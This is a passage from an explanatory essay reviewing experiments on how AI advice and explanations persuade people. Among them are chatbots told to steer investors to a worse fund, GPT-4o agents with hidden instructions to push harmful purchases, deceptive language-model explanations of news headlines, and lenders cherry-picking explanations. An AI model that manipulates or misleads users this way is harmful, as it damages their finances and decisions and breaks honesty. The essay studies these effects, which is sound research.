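In Efendic and colleagues' experiment, a technology seemed safer to people who read texts praising its benefits, but the texts contained no recommendations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a pilot study comparing types of AI explanation. Participants followed wrong recommendations 70.9 per cent of the time when the explanation was a predicted outcome, 62.5 per cent when it listed influential features, and 62.0 per cent when there was no explanation. Describing an outcome may therefore persuade people more than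 listing features. But participants varied widely, and people can follow wrong advice without underestimating a risk.

### Two funds, one of which is always better

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested financial advice with real payments. Investors first decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into a fictional share index in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked this index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 per cent of the final value, and fund B charged 6 units and 3 per cent.

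Someone who invests 50 units per period keeps (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units with fund A and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 with fund B, before any market movement. The market then multiplies both figures by the same amount, so fund A always pays more. For someone who invests 100 units, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so fund B always pays more. Fund B becomes the better choice above about 66.7 units.

Investment decisions are often hard to judge because a person who buys a risky fund may want the possible gain very much. This design avoids that difficulty because nobody who wants money has a reason to prefer a fund that pays less in every case.

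Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better fund. The others could consult a chatbot running GPT-5 mini or a human adviser. The researchers decided at random which fund each adviser should promote:

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
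| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. It gave bad advice because of its instructions, not because it couldn't work out which fund was better. When asked, the same model identified the better fund in 99 per cent of 1,000 test cases. The researchers gave the neutral chatbot no persuasion techniques.

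The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. Lay advisers influenced investors less than the bank's chatbot did, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. The chatbots' advantage over professionals is less certain because only 200 investors consulted a professional, and when the adviser promoted the worse fund, the difference from the chatbots was small enough to be due to chance.

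Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus from their choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make investors more sceptical, but the results barely differed from those with the neutral chatbot. However, investors did not know which fund would earn the bank a bonus, or how large it was. A more specific notice, such as "we earn more if you choose fund A", might have had a different effect.

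The chatbot also misled people who would probably have chosen well alone. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7 per cent chose the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Many of those without advice may have chosen the lower percentage fee out of habit, which was the right choice for the amount they invested. It was the wrong choice for people who invested less, and they chose correctly only 28.1 per cent of the time without advice.

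In the transcripts, chatbots discussed fees in 90.8 per cent of conversations and humans in 80.5 per cent, while arguments about risk were comparatively rare. Each fund had one lower fee, so an adviser could argue truthfully for either fund by emphasising that fee. The types of argument did not account for the chatbots' greater influence. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbots' conversations as more persuasive than the humans' (6.22 against 4.73 out of 9), and this rating accounted statistically for much of the difference in influence. A language model may rate its own style of argument more highly, although a model from another company gave similar results.

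This experiment shows that chatbots can talk people into a worse investment, but not that they can make people neglect risks. Both funds exposed investors to the same market, so the worse one didn't offer a greater chance of gain in exchange for more risk. People who chose it had misjudged a guaranteed cost. Giving both funds the same market exposure made one choice clearly wrong, but it also meant that investors didn't have to weigh a goal against a possible harm.

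### Costs that come later

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included some choices that do involve such a conflict. Its 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each participant read three requests from fictional users, and each request had one good option and three harmful ones.

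One harmful purchase had a low initial price but subscription fees that would eventually exceed the user's budget. Another was suspiciously cheap and had few or no reviews, and the third cost too much from the start. For emotional problems, one harmful option was avoidance, which might bring relief now but make things worse later.

Participants rated the four options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The agents all ran on GPT-4o. One tried to help, another had hidden instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants moved to a harmful option:

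| Agent | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The differences from the neutral agent have effect sizes of 0.64 to 0.68 (Cohen's h, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large). The figures for purchases in the study's abstract differ from those in the table. They are 35.8 per cent for the neutral agent and 62.3 per cent for the agent with only a hidden aim. These would produce an effect size of about 0.54 instead of the reported 0.68, so the table's figures are probably correct.

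The percentages include people who switched from one harmful option to another, so they overstate how many people abandoned a good choice. But the manipulative agents also made people less likely to improve their choices. For purchases, 31.7 per cent of people with the neutral agent switched to a better option, compared with about 5 per cent of those with either manipulative agent.

The agent with the list of tactics did not cause noticeably more harmful changes than the agent without it. In conversations about purchases, the agent with the list most often tried to create pleasant feelings (29.8 per cent of replies) or divert attention (23.1 per cent), both of which could plausibly make someone neglect a risk. The agent without the list may have used similar tactics unprompted, so the comparison cannot show whether the tactics mattered.

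The scenarios were hypothetical, and participants may have been easier to sway because they didn't have to pay the subscription fees. But they also had no goal of their own to overvalue. A person who wants a flat for her family probably feels more strongly about it than a participant feels about a stranger's fitness tracker, so the study could also underestimate how much an adviser can exploit a real desire. Sabour and colleagues measured preferences but did not measure how likely participants thought the later costs were.

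In a larger set of experiments, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with tasks on finance, health and public policy. Participants rated their beliefs from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI model, then were asked to make commitments, including one with real money. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but it was not consistently more successful where it used manipulative tactics more often.

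People in the control group read cards that were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided information. It does not test what happens when an explanation leaves out a risk.

### People who avoid explanations

A goal can also affect whether someone reads an explanation at all. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender and decide how to allocate real loans of 10,000 dollars between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation of them, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

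Some participants received a fixed bonus, while others received a bonus only if the borrower repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study, gives the amounts as 50 cents and one dollar. The repayment bonus made people more likely to look at the ratings. But it also made them about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation when they knew it might reveal that race and gender played a role.

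The difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, so participants did not simply dislike reading explanations. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the study's preregistration, describes this detail as whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even. Participants who learned that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers were also more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. Avoiding the explanation let people pursue the bonus without facing a reason to give it up.

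Chan assigned the bonuses at random, so the difference between the groups shows that a goal changed which information people sought. They wanted the rating, which helped them earn the bonus, but avoided an explanation that might have made them uncomfortable about earning it. The bank's client might similarly read the fund's growth forecast and skip the page about losses. She would then underestimate p or L even though the bank had given her accurate figures. However, the loan officers were avoiding evidence of unfairness to other people, and the client may be more curious about a danger to herself.

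Another experiment by Chan gives a more innocent reason for skipping explanations. Participants evaluated a loan that an AI had labelled high risk and said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in the borrower's employment had caused the label. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years on a professional course. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap had caused the label, they now had a reason to discount the label. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when the researcher took them through the reasoning.

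People may therefore skip an explanation because they don't realise how it would help. That could partly explain why fewer than half of the loan officers looked at one, but not why a repayment bonus reduced their interest mainly when race and gender were involved.

The loan officers were not manipulated into avoiding the explanation, because nobody chose or worded it to steer them and they were free to read it. But if a bank noticed that hopeful clients skip a page about losses and moved the worst figures there to increase sales, then on Klenk's indifference view it would be manipulating its clients.

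### Whether higher stakes make people more careful

People might pay more attention to risks when mistakes cost them money. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested how such pressure affects people's use of AI advice. They asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, before and after seeing an AI's verdict, which was wrong for half the reviews. Some workers received fixed pay. Others stood to lose either 80 cents of a $2 bonus or 10 cents of a $1 bonus for each wrong answer.

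In the first experiment, with 85 workers, those facing the larger penalty were more likely than those on fixed pay to change a wrong answer after good advice. They resisted bad advice about as well as those on fixed pay, while workers facing the smaller penalty resisted it less well. The claim that higher stakes helped people reject bad advice therefore rests on comparing the larger penalty with the smaller one, rather than with no penalty.

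In the second experiment, 76 workers also saw an explanation that highlighted words in the review. Workers who could lose a bonus now resisted bad advice less well than those on fixed pay, but the difference was statistically significant only for the smaller penalty. Haduong and Smith suspect that the explanations were too persuasive.

These results give little reason to expect that higher stakes will protect people. The significant effects were only about 0.02 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Accuracy stayed at 48 or 49 per cent, no better than guessing. The researchers also rejected about three-quarters of submissions, for reasons such as failed attention checks and the use of AI in written answers, so the remaining participants may not be typical.

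In later work, people still made mistakes when real money was at stake. Greubel and colleagues paid investors according to how their investments performed, yet about two-thirds chose the worse fund when a chatbot promoted it. They did not vary the size of the payments, so investors might have done even worse with nothing at stake. Chan varied what the payment depended on, which made people more interested in one kind of information and less interested in another.

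The size of the payment may matter less than what it rewards. Haduong and Smith rewarded correct answers, regardless of which answer was correct. The bank's client also benefits from being right, but she hopes to hear that the fund will pay for her flat. With more money at stake, she may check the fund more carefully or become more reluctant to hear bad news about it.

### How to test for goal over-valuation

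None of these experiments isolates goal over-valuation, because other causes could produce the same behaviour:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Greubel and colleagues | Choice between two funds | A mistake about fees |
| Sabour and colleagues | Preferences among four options | Trust in the agent |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Beliefs and commitments | One-sided information |
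| Chan | Choices to see information and allocate loans | Avoiding moral discomfort |
| Haduong and Smith | Judgements of hotel reviews | Difficulty of the task |

Studies by Finucane et al. and Efendic et al. measured how risky people thought technologies were before and after reading a text about them. But the texts did not come from an AI adviser, and the readers had no personal goal that depended on the technologies.

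A better test would vary how much participants want a prize. They could earn some money, rank several equally priced prizes, and then be randomly assigned to play for their favourite or least favourite. An AI adviser would recommend a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of winning the prize and a 30 per cent chance of losing a third of their earnings. Half the participants would read an explanation that mentioned only the possible win, and the other half would read one that also mentioned the possible loss.

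Everyone would first receive a sheet with the odds and amounts. If the explanation then left out the loss, people would still have that information, so any effect would have to come from how they used it.

Before and after the explanation, participants would state how much they would pay for the prize, how bad the loss would be, and how likely they thought it was, with a small reward for an accurate estimate. They would then accept or decline the gamble. The next day, they would review their figures and say whether they would make the same choice. Several results are possible after the explanation that covers only the prize:

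| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The estimated chance of loss falls | People underestimate the risk |
| The value of the prize rises, then falls back by the next day | People temporarily overvalue the goal |
| Neither changes, but more people accept a gamble that their own figures tell them to decline | People have stopped comparing the goal with the risk |
| None of these happens | The explanation has not made people neglect the risk |

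Comparing the two prizes helps identify why the explanation lowers people's estimates of the chance of loss. If estimates fall equally for both prizes, the explanation's wording is probably responsible. If they fall mainly when people are playing for their favourite prize, wanting the prize is part of the cause. To also study how much weight people give to later harm, researchers could take some participants' losses immediately and others' from a payment due in a month.

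The experiment would need roughly 3,100 participants, about 780 in each of its four groups. That number would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level if the explanation about the prize increased acceptance of the gamble from 50 to 60 per cent among people playing for their favourite prize and had no effect on the others. Greubel and colleagues had 3,700 participants, so a study of this size is feasible.

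## Why does an explanation make wrong advice more convincing?

A client with no opinion about technology funds and no plans to buy a flat may still trust the bank's AI adviser more once it gives a reason. Her beliefs and goals can't account for that, so the cause must be how people respond to explanations in general. Psychologists have found that people sometimes accept a reason that contains no information, think they understand more than they do, and believe a statement more readily when it is easy to read.

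### Reasons with nothing in them

For *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone approach people at a university photocopier and ask to go first. The person gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of everyone at a photocopier. The table shows how many people agreed:

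| Size of the favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

In a study by Langer and her colleagues, an empty reason for a request worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. They concluded that people react to the form of a request until granting it takes enough effort to be worth thinking about.

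The groups were small, so the gap between 60 and 93 per cent is only about five people. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes reported that people were less willing to give way when the reason was within the asker's control, so they must have been listening to the reason.

If people respond to advice as they did to requests to use the photocopier, an empty reason should sway the client over a trivial choice, such as which savings account to look at first, but not over what to do with 20,000 euros. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty reasons with an AI system in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. They trusted it about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. With so few people, similar ratings are weak evidence that the two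 kinds of explanation were equally effective, and people can trust a system more without following its bad advice.

### Thinking that one understands

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write a step-by-step explanation of how the devices worked, and then rate their understanding again. People's ratings fell after they tried to write the explanation. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much weaker for facts, procedures and film plots.

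The client may have the same illusion about the adviser. After reading that a growth fund gives her deposit the best chance of keeping pace with house prices, she may feel she knows why the adviser chose that fund. If someone asked her what would have made the adviser choose a bond fund instead, she would find that she couldn't answer.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for an illusion of understanding among 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers. Participants had to work out how a model behaved in general from SHAP explanations of individual predictions. They felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

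*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a set of studies on explanations of image-recognition models, found a smaller drop. After completing a task with an explanation method, participants rated their understanding of it at 3.8, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". They lowered this to 3.5 after learning their scores on the task. Some said they had expected to do better, so disappointment may have caused part of the drop.

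These people overestimated their understanding, but that does not prove the overestimate made them accept wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' participants did value explanations. To give up explanations, they wanted a model that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

### Length and fluency

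Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily people take in information. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read against the background. Fluency is harder to test in AI explanations, because rewriting a paragraph to make it smoother usually changes what it says.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

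In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) studied a more subjective task. They asked 124 Americans to classify news articles as left, centre or right, first alone and then with a label and explanation from GPT-4. Half the participants saw a one-sentence explanation and half saw one that made three points. Those who saw the longer version had about three times the odds of changing their answer. For example, if 10 per cent of people switched after the short version, three times the odds would mean that 25 per cent switched after the long one.

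People also became more confident after seeing the AI's answer, whether or not its label matched the one assigned to the article's publisher. But everyone saw an AI label and reread the article before giving the second rating, so the label or the rereading could have raised their confidence even without an explanation.

The comparison between short and long explanations also has a flaw. GPT-4 wrote the two sets in separate runs and labeled 8 of the 60 articles differently, so Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the label and explanation together, not to length alone. The long explanations gave three points rather than one, so people may also have changed their answers because they had more information to consider.

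### Wrong explanations of news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) directly compared wrong answers with and without wrong explanations to find out what the explanations add. The 589 American participants each judged 20 true and false news headlines. They rated a headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating.

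Some participants saw only a label saying that the headline was true or false, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. Both groups received some right and some wrong feedback. Danry and colleagues call the wrong feedback "deceptive", though GPT-3 had no plan to deceive anyone. The researchers gave it a headline followed by "This is false because" or "This is true because", and it completed the sentence. They chose 28 headlines with one honest and one deceptive explanation each, and found no significant differences between the two kinds in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

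The study's regression coefficients imply these average ratings:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Compared with a correct label, a wrong label on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding an explanation moved both ratings another 0.25 points in the wrong direction. The explanation had a smaller effect than the label, but it was enough to make false headlines more believable than true ones. People who saw only wrong labels still found true headlines slightly more believable.

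The study gives the explanation's added effect as 0.32 for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones. These are interaction coefficients, which measure how much an explanation's effect differs between conditions. Both are larger in magnitude than the actual change in ratings, which was 0.25 points.

Explanations do not always make a wrong answer more convincing. When another 610 people judged trivia statements instead of headlines, wrong labels changed their ratings even more, by 1.19 points for false statements and 1.38 for true ones, but explanations had no significant further effect. Perhaps people were so unsure about the trivia that the label alone persuaded them.

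Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, moving people's ratings 0.40 points further for true headlines and 0.29 points further for false ones. They had not preregistered this analysis. The measure also favours deceptive explanations, because someone who already rates a false headline at 2 can move down by only one point after an honest explanation but up by three after a deceptive one. The result therefore does not show that deceptive explanations are more persuasive when both kinds have the same room to move a rating.

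The quality of the argument mattered for false headlines. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. If the adviser called the fund safe "because it can never lose money", the explanation would be valid but false. "Because it was founded in 2009" might be true, but it would be invalid because a safe fund and an unsafe one could both have been founded that year.

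False headlines with an invalid explanation received an average rating of about 2.35, no higher than the 2.39 they received with a wrong label alone. Unlike the people at the photocopier, these participants were no more persuaded when they were given a reason that didn't support its conclusion. But when the AI called true headlines false, invalid explanations misled participants about as much as valid ones. Making people doubt a headline may take a weaker argument than making them believe one.

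Many of GPT-3's explanations had logical flaws that readers could notice. Newer models may generate more coherent arguments for the same false conclusions, which would leave readers fewer flaws to notice.

Participants' scores on a test of careful thinking made no significant difference to how much wrong labels or wrong explanations influenced them. They answered three questions from a cognitive reflection test, which uses problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In earlier research, people who did well on such tests were better at recognising false news. Three questions measure reflection only roughly, so the result does not rule out that careful thinking gives modest protection.

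People who trusted AI more were easier to mislead with a wrong label, but adding an explanation did not widen the gap between them and less trusting people. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. The researchers suspect these people were overconfident, but did not independently measure what they knew.

### Rationales in an innovation contest

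Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, studied written explanations in a real selection process. They asked 228 people, including 72 experts, to decide which of 48 entries should go on to the next round of the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. The evaluators worked without AI, with only a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

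Evaluators who received AI recommendations, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those who received none. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective criteria, which depend on the evaluator's own judgement, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry, or when it recommended failing one on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

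Lane and colleagues treat the rationales as plausible text rather than faithful explanations. They also recorded mouse movements. When the AI advised failing an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on that advice were more likely to overrule it, especially when they had a rationale. They may have been checking the rationale against the entry, or they may have disagreed first and then looked for a reason.

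Following a subjective recommendation is not necessarily a mistake, because a contest entry has no single correct score. A revised version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and also considers their quality. Lane and colleagues report that people screened entries better with either kind of AI help than alone, but that the rationales increased compliance without further improving quality. If the rationales had helped evaluators tell good recommendations from bad ones, the decisions should have improved.

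The evaluators agreed with the AI more when its rationale was persuasive and when its assessments were consistent across criteria. The researchers think people used a coherent story as a shortcut for judging the advice. The experiment didn't test fluency more directly than this. They also found signs that rationales made people more likely to reject unusual entries with high potential. A language model can easily write a sensible paragraph about why an unfamiliar idea might fail, and the evaluator has no past results to counter it with.

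MIT Solve, which received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, has since used an AI tool to screen them. It says the tool halved screening time without reducing quality, and that novice reviewers benefited most. The recommendation alone may provide most of that benefit, since the rationales did not improve decisions in the experiment.

### Accepting an answer is not confirmation bias

Kim and colleagues gave an early warning about convincing explanations. They recruited 950 people online to evaluate four methods of explaining how a model had classified a photograph, for example by bird species. Two methods used heatmaps to mark the parts of the photograph that mattered most to the classification, and two compared parts of it with earlier examples. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right.

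Participants believed 66 to 76 per cent of the correct predictions and 54 to 67 per cent of the wrong ones, depending on the method and the set of photographs. In a harder task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the right one. When the model's prediction was wrong, they picked the right answer only 26 to 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

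The researchers attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, which favours what a person already believes. But these participants were accepting the AI's answer and had little belief of their own to confirm, since most would not have known the bird species and the researchers had also hidden the names of the predicted categories.

The two tendencies have opposite effects when the AI disagrees with someone. Suppose the client thinks bond funds are best and the adviser wrongly recommends the technology fund. Confirmation bias would make her find fault with the adviser's explanation, while a tendency to accept the AI's answer would make her give up her view. To tell them apart, researchers must record what people think before the AI answers.

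Kim and colleagues may mean that participants adopted the AI's answer as a hypothesis and then noticed only the details that fitted it. That would resemble confirmation bias, except that it would start with participants accepting the AI's suggestion.

The study also can't show that explanations caused the acceptance, because every participant saw them. The researchers didn't include a group without explanations because the category names were hidden, so that group would have had nothing to judge. Participants may instead have assumed that a model is usually right and said "correct" whenever they were unsure.

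### Explanations that people hardly read

An explanation's content can persuade people only if they read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each of the 283 participants analysed made 15 predictions, and after each one saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the influential factors as coloured highlights, a bar chart or written text.

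In one explanation shown to some participants, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed it. In 44.8 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

The hidden instruction makes people look more careless than they were. It appeared in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the answer the AI then suggested, so they had little reason to read further. In general, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They also took the task seriously enough to raise their accuracy from 65.5 per cent alone to 72.3 per cent with the AI. But the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, so they would have done about as well by always following it.

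When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their answer 42.9 per cent of the time (48 per cent when the AI was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong). The odds of changing were 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart, while highlights had no significant effect. All three formats gave the same kind of information, which suggests that presentation matters. But the estimates are very imprecise (the one for text could plausibly be from 2 to 22), and the researchers tested text and bar charts in a later round with a different AI model.

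Experience with AI seemed to change the effect of text. The table shows how often people with written explanations abandoned their first answer for the AI's:

| Participants | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

For people without experience, a written explanation was almost as convincing when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Spillner and colleagues had not planned this analysis and did not test the difference between right and wrong advice within each group. People took about four times as long to make their final choice with text as with no explanation, so the text did not persuade them merely by being there. They may have read it and found nothing that revealed the error.

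### When explanations make checking cheap

Explanations can also help people reject wrong advice. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. On this account, accepting an unchecked answer isn't necessarily a bias, and whether an explanation helps depends on how much easier it makes checking.

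In simplified form, a person should check if

q × B > C

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, B is what she would save by catching the error, and C is the cost of checking. Suppose the client thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the adviser has chosen a bad fund, which would cost her 1,000 euros. Comparing funds would take an afternoon that she values at 80 euros. Checking is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 euros to her, so she should do it.

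An explanation can change this calculation in two ways. If a fluent paragraph convinces her that the chance of error is only 5 per cent, checking is worth 50 euros to her and she no longer does it. But if the explanation also shows her where to find the fund's fees and past losses, so that checking takes only 10 euros' worth of her time, she should check even at 5 per cent. An explanation is most likely to stop people from catching a bad recommendation when it raises their trust without making the recommendation easier to check.

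Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. In difficult mazes, an explanation that marked the route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit. It made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve with little effort. People also relied on the AI too much when the explanation was hard to follow, and less when they could earn more by being right.

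Later experiments partly support this. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, who led the *HIVE* study, and other colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers from a language model. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Sources make a claim easier to check, and readers can spot an inconsistency without looking anything up.

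The account also fits the innovation contest, where rationales had their clearest effect on subjective criteria that evaluators could not check against a fact. It fits less well with Haduong and Smith's finding that larger penalties did little to protect people from bad advice, although their task may have been too hard for extra effort to help. It also does not explain why explanations did not affect the trivia judgements, which were probably no easier to check than the headlines.

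Mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone can fully check a marked route by following it until they reach the exit or hit a wall. The client can likewise check the fund's fees and past returns, but no explanation can let her check a forecast of house prices over the next six years.

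## How can an explanation be fitted to steer its reader?

Someone who controls an AI explanation can steer its reader without changing the AI's output. They can choose the most convenient of several accurate explanations, adjust an explanation to suit people's predicted reactions, or change the evidence and tone that accompany a fixed answer. Training an AI system on its users' approval can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

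### Choosing among explanations that disagree

Suppose the bank also uses a simple model to decide on loans. Applicants get one point for every 1,000 euros of annual income and three for every year in their current job. They lose four points for every existing loan, and need 60 points to get a new one. A man who earns 30,000 euros a year, has been in his job for four years and has three loans gets 30 + 12 − 12 = 30 points, so the bank refuses him.

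His SHAP scores depend on whose average the bank compares him with. Say that applicants as a whole earn 34,000 euros on average, with eight years in their jobs and one loan, while successful applicants earn 50,000 euros, with nine years and one loan. SHAP then gives two rankings for the same refusal:

| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with successful applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Years in job | −12 | −15 |
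| Existing loans | −8 | −8 |
| Income | −4 | −20 |

Income matters least in one column and most in the other. Both columns are correct, since each adds up to the difference between his score and the average used for that column (24 points and 43 points). If the bank wanted to avoid questions about why it penalises recent job changes, it could truthfully tell him that his income counted against him most.

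Different explanation methods can give different explanations for the same output, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) gave an early overview of how companies could exploit it. They argue that a complicated model usually has no single "true internal reason" for its output, so every explanation method must rely on its own assumptions. A company can switch methods or change a method's settings. Some methods, including LIME, also use random sampling, so a company can rerun them until it gets an explanation it likes.

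For one refused application from an Australian credit dataset, several programs looked for changes that would have reversed the refusal. One changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only their other investments, and a third changed all 14 facts in the file, including the applicant's sex. By switching programs, a lender could bring any of the 14 facts into the explanation.

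People can choose between explanations without a selfish motive. *XALIGN* (2026) cites interviews by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues in which data scientists described disagreement between explanation methods as common in their work. According to *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of explanations for text summaries, experts who face conflicting explanations fall back on arbitrary rules of thumb. If experts have no agreed way to choose, it is hard to tell whether a company chose an explanation out of self-interest or habit.

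Goethals and colleagues describe several possible motives. A lender could hide discrimination by telling a rejected applicant to double her income, when she would also have got the loan if she belonged to another demographic group. It could give practical suggestions to applicants it wants and useless ones, such as being much younger, to applicants it doesn't want. An online platform could try to keep users on the site by showing each group the explanations that fit its existing beliefs.

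*Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) proposes making money from explanations by having advertisers bid to appear beside them, and discusses the dangers. For example, a rejected job applicant might read that knowing the programming language Python would have got her an interview, and see an advert for a Python course alongside. The employer would then have a reason to prefer explanations that advertisers pay well for, and even to add unnecessary factors that attract more bids. Explanations for consumers were still rare in 2023, so this was a forecast about a possible market.

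Cherry-picking is hard to prove because a company can also choose its criterion afterwards. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher on the criterion that is supposed to govern the choice. In one of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros. Two of the five counterfactuals that would have reversed the decision are:

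| What would have had to be different | Number of changes | Distance from her real file |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 28,000 euros, and male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of 26,000 euros, a permanent job, and aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The distance puts income and age on a scale from 0 to 1 and counts a change of sex or job type as 1. The counterfactual that mentions sex has a distance of √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044, and the other has a distance of √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025. A lender that had promised to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes would have to reveal that her sex mattered. If it sees both results before announcing a criterion, it can say that it always picks the smallest distance, a standard and reasonable-sounding rule. Hinns and colleagues also found that explanations often vary more for ordinary technical reasons than because of cherry-picking, so even an auditor with full access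 to the procedure may not be able to detect cherry-picking.

This work shows that companies can choose which explanation to give, but not how readers respond to it. Goethals and colleagues' paper is conceptual, and Hinns and colleagues studied what auditors can detect. The refused applicant would probably treat the explanation he received as the only one, which would be selection neglect. This is an inference from studies such as Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle.

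### Predicting how readers will react

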